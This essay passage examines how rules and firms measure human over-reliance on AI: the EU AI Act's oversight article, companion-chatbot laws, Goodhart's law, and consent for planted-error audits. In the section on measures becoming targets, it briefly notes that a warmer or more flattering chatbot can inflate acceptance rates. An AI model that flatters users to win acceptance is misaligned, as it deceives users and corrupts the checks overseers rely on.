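Few rules require anyone to measure reliance. The EU AI Act comes closest, in its article on human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable the people who oversee a system "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

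Awareness of automation bias is close to a stated belief, and a reviewer who can define the bias may still accept 58% of wrong answers. The AI Act's awareness clause sets no rate for such errors and requires no test. The same article also says that people must be able to oversee the system effectively, which gives regulators some ground to ask how many errors the overseers catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a bookkeeper may accept an answer because of a deadline her employer set.

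The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, migration and border work. But the article does not require anyone to record how often the two people confirm the system's matches.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, a July 2026 amendment moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, on its page *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, gives 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under existing sector laws, such as those on medical devices.

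The voluntary 2024 profile for generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists automation bias, over-reliance and emotional entanglement among the risks that organisations should manage, but it does not set an acceptable level for any of them.

Laws on companion chatbots concentrate on disclosure and suicide. California's, passed in 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. New York's requires reminders during long conversations that the companion is not human. These reminders address what people believe, and the man who called his knight "lines of code" would already have agreed with them. The number of referrals can rise either because more users are in distress or because the company has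 become better at noticing distress. Neither law, as passed, requires companies to measure dependence or lost contact with friends.

### When a measure becomes a target

A measure that works well as evidence can stop working once people are rewarded for improving it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a company can raise trust ratings without making its product any better. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, O'Donnell quotes the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who thinks dropping disclaimers may be one way for companies to win trust as they compete for users. Acceptance rates have the same weakness, since a warmer or more flattering chatbot can raise them.

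Behavioural targets can go wrong too. Suppose the firm tells staff who accept everything to reject at least 5% of answers, and they comply by rejecting answers at random. They would reject 4,900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, losing as many right answers as under the required check but catching fewer than a quarter as many errors. If the target were for opening sources, staff would open many pages without reading them. People may also answer a reflection prompt by typing "looks fine" without reflecting.

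The firm can make cheating harder by tracking pairs of measures that are difficult to game together. For example, staff who rejected every answer would catch all the wrong ones but also reject all the right ones. The firm can also audit finished returns, which staff can't improve just by clicking accept or reject, and keep the chatbot's supplier from seeing the planted errors.

### Consent to measurement that people can't see

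Planted errors work only if people don't know which answers are planted, so the firm has to mislead its staff to some extent, but it doesn't have to hide the programme. Airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine, and the staff know this. The accounting firm could tell everyone before they start that some answers will be tests, reveal each test as soon as the person accepts or rejects the answer, and block planted errors from reaching a client's return.

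Knowing about the tests will probably make staff more careful. That would distort a study of how they behave unobserved, but the firm mainly wants fewer errors, so it could keep the tests running. It should also promise not to discipline anyone over the results, because the threat of discipline would give staff a reason to reject anything unusual, and the figures for individuals are too noisy to justify punishment.

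Planting errors to test the public is harder to justify. Someone who asks a chatbot about her medicine has no colleague to catch the mistake, and accepting a general line in the terms of service is not meaningful consent to being tested this way. For public products, companies should study the errors that happen anyway and tell the people affected when they find a serious one.

Experiments on companion apps may themselves cause harm. A company could learn a lot about dependence by secretly making a companion colder for a random half of its users, but some of those users would feel the kind of loss that Replika's users described. The company can learn much of the same from changes it has to make anyway, if it asks for users' consent and starts measuring before the change.
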